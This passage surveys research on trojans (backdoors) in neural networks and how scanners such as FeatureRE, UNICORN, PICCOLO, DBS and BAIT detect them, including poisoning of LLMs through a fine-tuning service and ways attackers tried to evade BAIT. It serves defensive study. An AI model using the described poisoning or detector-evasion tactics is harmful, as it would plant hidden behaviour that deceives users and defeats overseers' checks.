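It is debatable whether a scanner should flag natural backdoors. Liu and colleagues argue that they are inevitable and that a model's maker should not be blamed for them. But an attacker can use one without having planted anything. Tao and colleagues give the example of a person who wears the same unusual glasses in every training photograph. The model may then misidentify anyone else wearing them as that person. Reese and colleagues warn that natural backdoors make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear.

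*Training with More Confidence* (2022), by Wang, Ding, Zhai and Ma, addresses both planted and natural backdoors. It changes the training process so that the network is less likely to form the simple, nearly linear shortcuts behind them. This suits a company that trains its own model on data it does not fully trust, but it does not help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

### Triggers without a patch

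Ma also worked on attacks that make a patch search largely useless. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2021), Cheng, Liu, Ma and Zhang used a change in the style of the whole photograph as the trigger. They then trained the network not to rely on simple signs of that style, a step they call detoxification. This made the trojan depend on more complex features, and existing scanners missed it. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) also makes the change hard for people to see. It slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image and disguises the loss with dithering, a fine scatter of pixels. *BEAGLE* (2023), which Ma co-wrote, contains further examples of inversion methods that work against one attack and fail against another.

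In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues traced the problem to the assumption in earlier inversion methods that a trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. A style change has no such pattern, but it may still have a consistent effect deeper in the network. Their method, FeatureRE, looks for that effect.

The activations at an inner layer can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. Pictures of cats, trucks and birds normally land in different places. Wang and colleagues observed that when the pictures carry the trigger, their points lie on a common hyperplane, a flat slice through the space. The points match in the directions that encode the trojan but still differ in those that encode the ordinary content. FeatureRE therefore searches for a change to the image that brings the activations onto such a slice, with limits on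 how far the image may change. The slice can involve many neurons, so the method does not need ABS's assumption that a single neuron exposes the trojan.

Reese and colleagues report that FeatureRE identified trojaned models with 93% accuracy in tests that included patches and WaNet. When Wang and colleagues used the recovered triggers to repair the models, the attack success rate fell to 0.26% and accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same.

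UNICORN, which Wang, Mei, Zhai and Ma published in 2023, extends the idea to more kinds of trigger. It treats each one as a replacement of some part of the input, provided that one first describes the input in the right terms. A patch replaces pixels, but another trigger might replace certain frequencies, much as one could replace the bass notes in a recording. In symbols, the altered image is

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·p)

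where φ converts the image x into another description, m marks what to replace, p is the replacement, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into pixels. Neural Cleanse is the special case in which φ does nothing. UNICORN searches for φ, m and p together, while trying to keep the neurons that carry the trojan separate from the rest.

In tests with eight attacks and nine network designs, the triggers UNICORN recovered had an average attack success rate of 95.60%. This measures how well the triggers work on trojaned models, while FeatureRE's 93% measures how often it tells trojaned models from clean ones, so the two figures are not comparable. A search as flexible as UNICORN's might also find effective triggers in clean models, so its false alarm rate matters at least as much as its attack success rate.

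### Models that detect many objects

Object detectors are harder to scan than classifiers because they draw boxes around many objects and label each one, so the scanner has to guess the victim class, the target label, the trigger's position and the boxes it affects. Reese and colleagues write that existing scanners, including ABS and Neural Cleanse, took 50 hours per model on average, 300 times the contest limit. Ma's group published two methods for scanning detectors. *Django* (2023), by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives more weight in the search to the boxes that the trigger affects most. ODSCAN (2024) starts with all the boxes, runs the search for a few steps and continues with those where the detector's confidence in the target label stands out. It also restricts the trigger to a polygon, since a physical attacker can stick a patch on an object but can't easily alter the whole scene.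 On 594 contest models, ODSCAN reached an accuracy of 0.94, against 0.61 for adapted versions of earlier scanners, and took a few hundred seconds per model. Because of natural weaknesses, some patches fool a clean detector more than half the time, while a recovered trojan trigger may work only 50% to 70% of the time, so ODSCAN also compares the detector's confidence in each box.

### What the contest showed

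The Purdue-led team's inversion methods had ROC-AUC scores of 0.90 to 0.92 in the four image classification rounds listed in the final report, 0.92 to 0.94 in five text rounds, and 0.96 and 0.93 in two object detection rounds. A score of 0.90 means a randomly chosen trojaned model ranks above a randomly chosen clean one 90% of the time. Other teams sometimes did better. In the fourth image round, for example, SRI scored 0.93 and the Purdue-led team 0.90. The results are still good evidence for trigger inversion, because NIST ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contest, especially as models grew larger.

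The detectors did not transfer well, though. The programme's evaluators ran each image round's submissions on models from the other rounds. The team's detectors from rounds two and three did poorly on round four, although the task was still image classification, but its round-four detectors did well on round two and passably on round three. Moving between images and text was even harder, and teams had to do substantial new work for each domain.

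Reese and colleagues also note that inversion assumes a consistent trigger that is small, at least in its effect on the network's features. It works less well when several triggers lead to the same label, or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. Ma co-wrote work showing that an attack called GRASP can defeat inversion methods that rely on gradients.

Removing a trojan turned out to be harder than finding one. To score attempts at removal, the programme used a measure called fidelity:

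fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀

S₀ and S₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and A₀ and A₁ are the corresponding accuracies on clean inputs. A perfect repair scores 1, and a method that stops the trojan by ruining the model scores close to 0. In an image round, deleting some of the weights scored 0.52. A method from SRI, which learned from known trojaned models how to correct a network's activations, scored 0.97 in one table of the report and 0.94 in the text. After that repair, the triggers still worked on 7% of the inputs that carried them. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since a defender can weaken a trojan but cannot be certain it is gone.

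## 2022 to 2026: language models, image generators and the ownership of data

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images because a search can adjust pixels in small steps but can't do the same with words. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. This lookup gives the search no gradient to follow. The search could adjust the embeddings directly, but it would usually end at numbers that match no token. BERT, a widely used language model from Google, has about 30,000 tokens but 768 numbers in each embedding, so real tokens occupy a tiny part of the space of possible embeddings.

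*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest model whose trigger was the word "immensity". A search over embeddings found one that changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the closest real word, "lankan", did so on only 25% of them. A search over tokens also failed. The tokens for "immensity" are "im", "men" and "sity", but the search returned "im", "van" and "duty", which worked 70% of the time.

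PICCOLO searches over whole words. It inserts an unknown word into ordinary sentences and represents it by a vector x with one entry for each of 7,000 common words. Each entry is the probability that the unknown word is that one. Two tables convert the vector into embeddings:

e = x · A · B

A lists the tokens that make up each word, and B holds the embedding of each token. Multiplication is smooth, so the search can raise one word's probability a little at a time. For a known word, x is 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, and the formula gives the same result as the ordinary lookup. A also links the tokens of each word, so "im", "men" and "sity" rise at the same pace and the search finds "immensity".

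### Testing a model's reaction to single words

PICCOLO tries the most likely words alone and in pairs, and reports a trojan if any word or pair changes the model's answer on more than 90% of the sentences. This test fails for long triggers. One contest model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair from it changed the answer often enough. A search is unlikely to recover all seven words, so PICCOLO also tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any one of them.

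The test uses the vector in which the model summarises a whole sentence before classifying it. PICCOLO trains a simple linear classifier to tell from this vector whether a given word is in the sentence. The classifier's weights, θ, show where the model records the word's presence. PICCOLO then varies each entry of the summary vector and measures how far the target label's score moves, which gives a second list of numbers, I. The word's score is

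d = θ · I

The score is large when the entries that record the word also decide the label. PICCOLO reports a trojan if the score exceeds 170, a threshold that Liu and colleagues chose from experience. In the model with the seven-word trigger, "belief" scored 193. In a clean model used for comparison, the highest score was 119.

Across 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, PICCOLO had a ROC-AUC of around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA and 0.53 for T-Miner, two earlier methods. PICCOLO also worked on triggers that were sentence structures or paraphrase styles, because the attacks that created them overused certain words, such as "when you" at the start of a clause. It ranked first in two of its three TrojAI text rounds. In the other, the training and test models shared many triggers, which gave an advantage to detectors that had learned those triggers.

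PICCOLO's main weakness is its 7,000-word dictionary. When the trigger words were not in it, PICCOLO found only 53% to 58% of trojaned models. A 21,000-word dictionary, the largest the team's graphics processor could hold, raised this to between 85% and 87%.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, introduced DBS, another method for recovering backdoor triggers. DBS starts with a blend of all the tokens and gradually narrows it towards a single one, because a search limited to single tokens from the start would soon get stuck on a poor choice. Reese and colleagues report that retraining models with the triggers DBS recovered cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

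### BAIT: searching for the planted sentence

Both methods were built for classifiers, which have few possible outputs, so a scanner can try each label in turn. A large language model can output any text, which leaves too many possibilities to try. Meta's LLaMA2, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000⁷ sequences of seven tokens. Searching for the trigger and the planted output together also failed. On one trojaned model, four search methods only got the error down to about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and output gave 0.1.

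*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for the attacker's planted output instead of the trigger, a method called target inversion. This works because a language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. An attacker who trains the model to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also trains it to predict each word of that sentence from the previous ones. Given the first word, the model is likely to continue with the rest, even without the trigger.

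Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit for this effect:

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m))/(|V|−1)]

Q(t) is the average probability, across all kinds of prompt, that the model produces word t of the planted sentence after the words before it. The sentence has m words, ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. α is the probability that the model gives the whole planted sentence when the trigger is present, and β is the same probability for ordinary answers. Because the vocabulary is so large, the last term is close to zero and the poisoning rate cancels out, leaving a lower limit of roughly α^((t+1)/m). The limit therefore depends mostly on how well the trojan works. With α = 0.8, a ten-word sentence and only 1% of the data poisoned, it is at least 0.78 at every step, so the planted word is more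 likely than all the others combined. The derivation assumes that the trigger and the planted sentence never occur in the clean data. If they do, real values can fall below the limit.

BAIT tests each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a planted sentence. It begins the model's answers to 20 unrelated prompts with that token and averages the model's predictions for the next one. If the token does begin a planted sentence, the same continuation is likely for every prompt; otherwise the predictions vary with the prompt's subject. BAIT adds the most likely next token and repeats the process, up to 20 tokens. It then averages the probabilities along the sequence and reports a trojan if the average exceeds 0.9.

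With only 20 prompts, the averages can be wrong. In one model, the planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", BAIT's average was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so always choosing the likeliest token would have missed the trojan. BAIT measures how evenly the probability is spread, using entropy, and decides what to do next:

- If one token clearly leads, BAIT accepts it.
- If several are close, it tries the top five and looks one step ahead. Here the best next word after "are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".
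- If the probability is spread widely, it gives up on that starting token.

In a test on ten models, always choosing the most likely token gave a ROC-AUC of 0.70. Looking ahead at every step raised it to 1.00 but took 3,076 seconds per model. Looking ahead only when needed also gave 1.00 and took 538 seconds per model.

The main comparison covered 122 models. The five other methods were DBS and four search methods from other researchers, all adapted to look for a trigger and an output together:

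| Model and training data | Models | BAIT, ROC-AUC | Best other method | BAIT, seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, Alpaca | 20 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 290 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Alpaca | 20 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1,013 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 357 |
| Gemma-7B, Alpaca | 20 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 2,395 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Self-Instruct | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 268 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Self-Instruct | 10 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1,346 |
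| Mistral-7B, Self-Instruct | 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 315 |
| LLaMA2-7B, TrojAI | 12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 369 |

BAIT averaged 0.98 and the other methods about 0.61. Gemma took longest because its vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, and BAIT has to try them all as starting points. Shen and colleagues tested 153 models in total. The TrojAI final report counts 125 because it leaves out 20 larger models and eight models used to test four newer attacks. BAIT also scored 1.00 on the larger models and detected all four of the newer attacks.

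The remaining three were closed OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT could scan them because it needs only the probabilities of a model's output tokens, not its weights. It flagged all three, recovered two of the planted outputs exactly, and did not flag three clean models fine-tuned in the same way.

BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the TrojAI language-model round, and did so again on its first attempt, without any tuning, after NIST revised the round. This shows that BAIT works on models its makers had not seen, but not that it is better than every alternative, since SRI's detector also reached 1.00. Wang, Zhang and colleagues independently observed the behaviour that BAIT relies on, in which trojaned language models produce the planted sentence with unusually high and consistent confidence. They called this "sequence lock".

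### What a fixed sentence leaves out

BAIT mainly targets trojans that produce the same sentence every time. Shen and colleagues tried planting 10 or 20 paraphrases of one message instead. BAIT detected the models when 20% of the training data was poisoned. It missed them at 10%, but the trigger then worked only about half the time. They also tested an attacker who trains the model to break the links between the planted words. The attacker had to alter 40% of the training examples to get under BAIT's threshold. This cut the quality of the model's ordinary answers by a third and made the planted sentence appear without the trigger on about one prompt in ten, and a buyer would probably notice both problems.

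Other trojans have no fixed sentence to find. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, studied models that attackers had trained to write insecure code. The same security flaw can appear with different variable and file names, so BAIT may not recognise the repetition. Harmless repetition in code, such as lists of months, can also set off false alarms. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the planted code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. Their own scanner compares the structure of the code instead of its exact words. It was over 97% accurate on 117 models, but the user has to specify which kinds of flaw to look for. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes another kind of trojan that BAIT did not detect.

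A trojan that works only some of the time may also be harder to find. In the TrojAI language-model round, every trojan had to succeed on more than 95% of inputs carrying its trigger. Four teams, including the Purdue-led one, had perfect scores. The programme's evaluators later ran each of these teams' best detector on 12 models with less reliable trojans. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Since the Purdue-led team was one of the four, these results may apply to BAIT. An attacker whose trigger reaches many users, or the same user many times, may not need it to work every time.

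Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". They argue that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. This seems to conflict with the perfect scores in their own contest, but the contest models had about seven billion parameters and used fixed phrases as triggers and outputs. The report lists larger frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents as future work. BAIT's results on models of up to 70 billion parameters suggest that size alone does not prevent detection. The variety of possible triggers and outputs is a more serious problem.

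The evaluators also trained linear classifiers on the language models' activations to recognise when a trojan was active. The best classifier for each trojan had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth layer. The signal was stronger when the attacker had trained the model to give the planted output immediately after the trigger (0.998) than at a random later point (0.865). People cannot yet use this method to check a suspect model they have downloaded, because training the classifiers required examples of the trigger.

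Someone who has the training data can search it instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, argue that a model memorises a text trojan through repetition. They therefore look for words, phrases and sentence structures that recur in the data and test whether these set off the trojan.

### Trojans in image generators, and a use for them

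Image generators can contain trojans too. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. A trojaned model turns any noise carrying the trigger into the attacker's chosen picture. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2024) detects and removes these trojans. The trigger shifts the noise away from its normal distribution, and the trojaned model has to preserve this shift from step to step. Elijah searches for a shift that behaves this way and checks whether the resulting pictures are suspiciously alike. To remove the trojan, it retrains the model to treat shifted noise like ordinary noise. In tests on hundreds of models and three kinds of attack, it detected nearly all the trojans and almost eliminated their effect, with little loss of image quality.

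*DIAGNOSIS* (2024), by Wang, Chen, Lyu, Metaxas and Ma, protects artists by using the same weakness, that models pick up hidden patterns from their training data. Before publishing a set of images, the owner "coats" them with a barely visible warp, similar to the one in the WaNet attack. A model trained on the coated images tends to reproduce the warp in the pictures it generates. The owner can also coat only some of the images and tie the warp to a trigger in their captions, so that it appears only when a prompt contains that trigger.

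To check a suspect model, the owner trains a detector to tell coated images from uncoated ones, generates a batch of pictures with the model and measures what share the detector labels as coated. Some pictures will look warped by chance, and the detector makes mistakes, so the owner uses a statistical test and accuses the model's maker only if the share is too high for these to explain. Wang and colleagues tested the method on two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion and VQ Diffusion, and it correctly identified which models had been trained on protected images. The owner only needs to be able to generate pictures with the suspect model. However, the owner must coat the images before anyone copies them, so the method cannot protect work that is already online.

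### Tracing a picture to its model

A related problem is to find out whether a particular model made a particular picture. The usual solution is a watermark, a hidden signal that the model adds to its output, but this works only if the model's maker added one. In *Where Did I Come From?* (2023), Wang, Chen and colleagues used inversion instead. Given a model M and a picture x, they search for the input z that minimises

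distance(M(z), x)

If M made the picture, some input to M reproduces it almost exactly, whereas M's best match for a picture from another model or a camera usually remains visibly different. Plain pictures are easier to reproduce than detailed ones, whichever model made them, so the method adjusts the reproduction error for the picture's difficulty.

Stable Diffusion and similar models generate an image in a compressed form, called the latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels. In *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?*, Wang, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) search only for the latent. They start from the model's own compressed version of the picture, which was critical for finding a good match. The method was accurate on Stable Diffusion, and they suggest that a decoder leaves a kind of natural watermark on everything it produces. The method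 probably cannot distinguish between two models that share a decoder, as many variants of Stable Diffusion do.

A model's output can also infringe someone's rights. In *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues found that leading image and video generators produced close likenesses of protected characters such as Spider-Man, sometimes from prompts that described the characters without naming them. Their remedy checks an image for likely infringement and, if it finds any, steers the generation away from the character, without retraining the model.

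### Marks on video and code

Ma has recently both built watermarks and tested their limits. Video is difficult to mark because an editor can drop, insert or reorder frames. *VIDSTAMP* (2025), by Teymoorianfard, Ma and Houmansadr, trains a video generator's decoder to hide a separate message in each frame or short segment, so the messages can also show where someone has edited the video. The version they tested hid 48 bits per frame and recovered 95% of them correctly, with almost no loss of visual quality.

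Many watermarks for AI-written code work by making the model slightly favour certain short sequences of tokens, which a detector later counts. In *Disappearing Ink* (2025), Zhang, Bagdasarian, Zhai and Ma prove, under one assumption that they checked by experiment, that such watermarks cannot survive rewriting that changes a program's text but not what it does. When they tested three watermarking schemes against such rewriting, detection fell to about chance. Earlier evaluations had mostly used much milder changes, which made the watermarks look more robust than they are.

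*Train in Vain* (2026) protects collections of code by adding short fragments to some of the programs. The programs still compile and run as before, but a model trained on the collection learns less from it. The method is meant to discourage people from training on the code without permission, whereas DIAGNOSIS gives an owner evidence after someone has used the data. The owner would have to keep a clean copy for anyone who has permission to train on the code.
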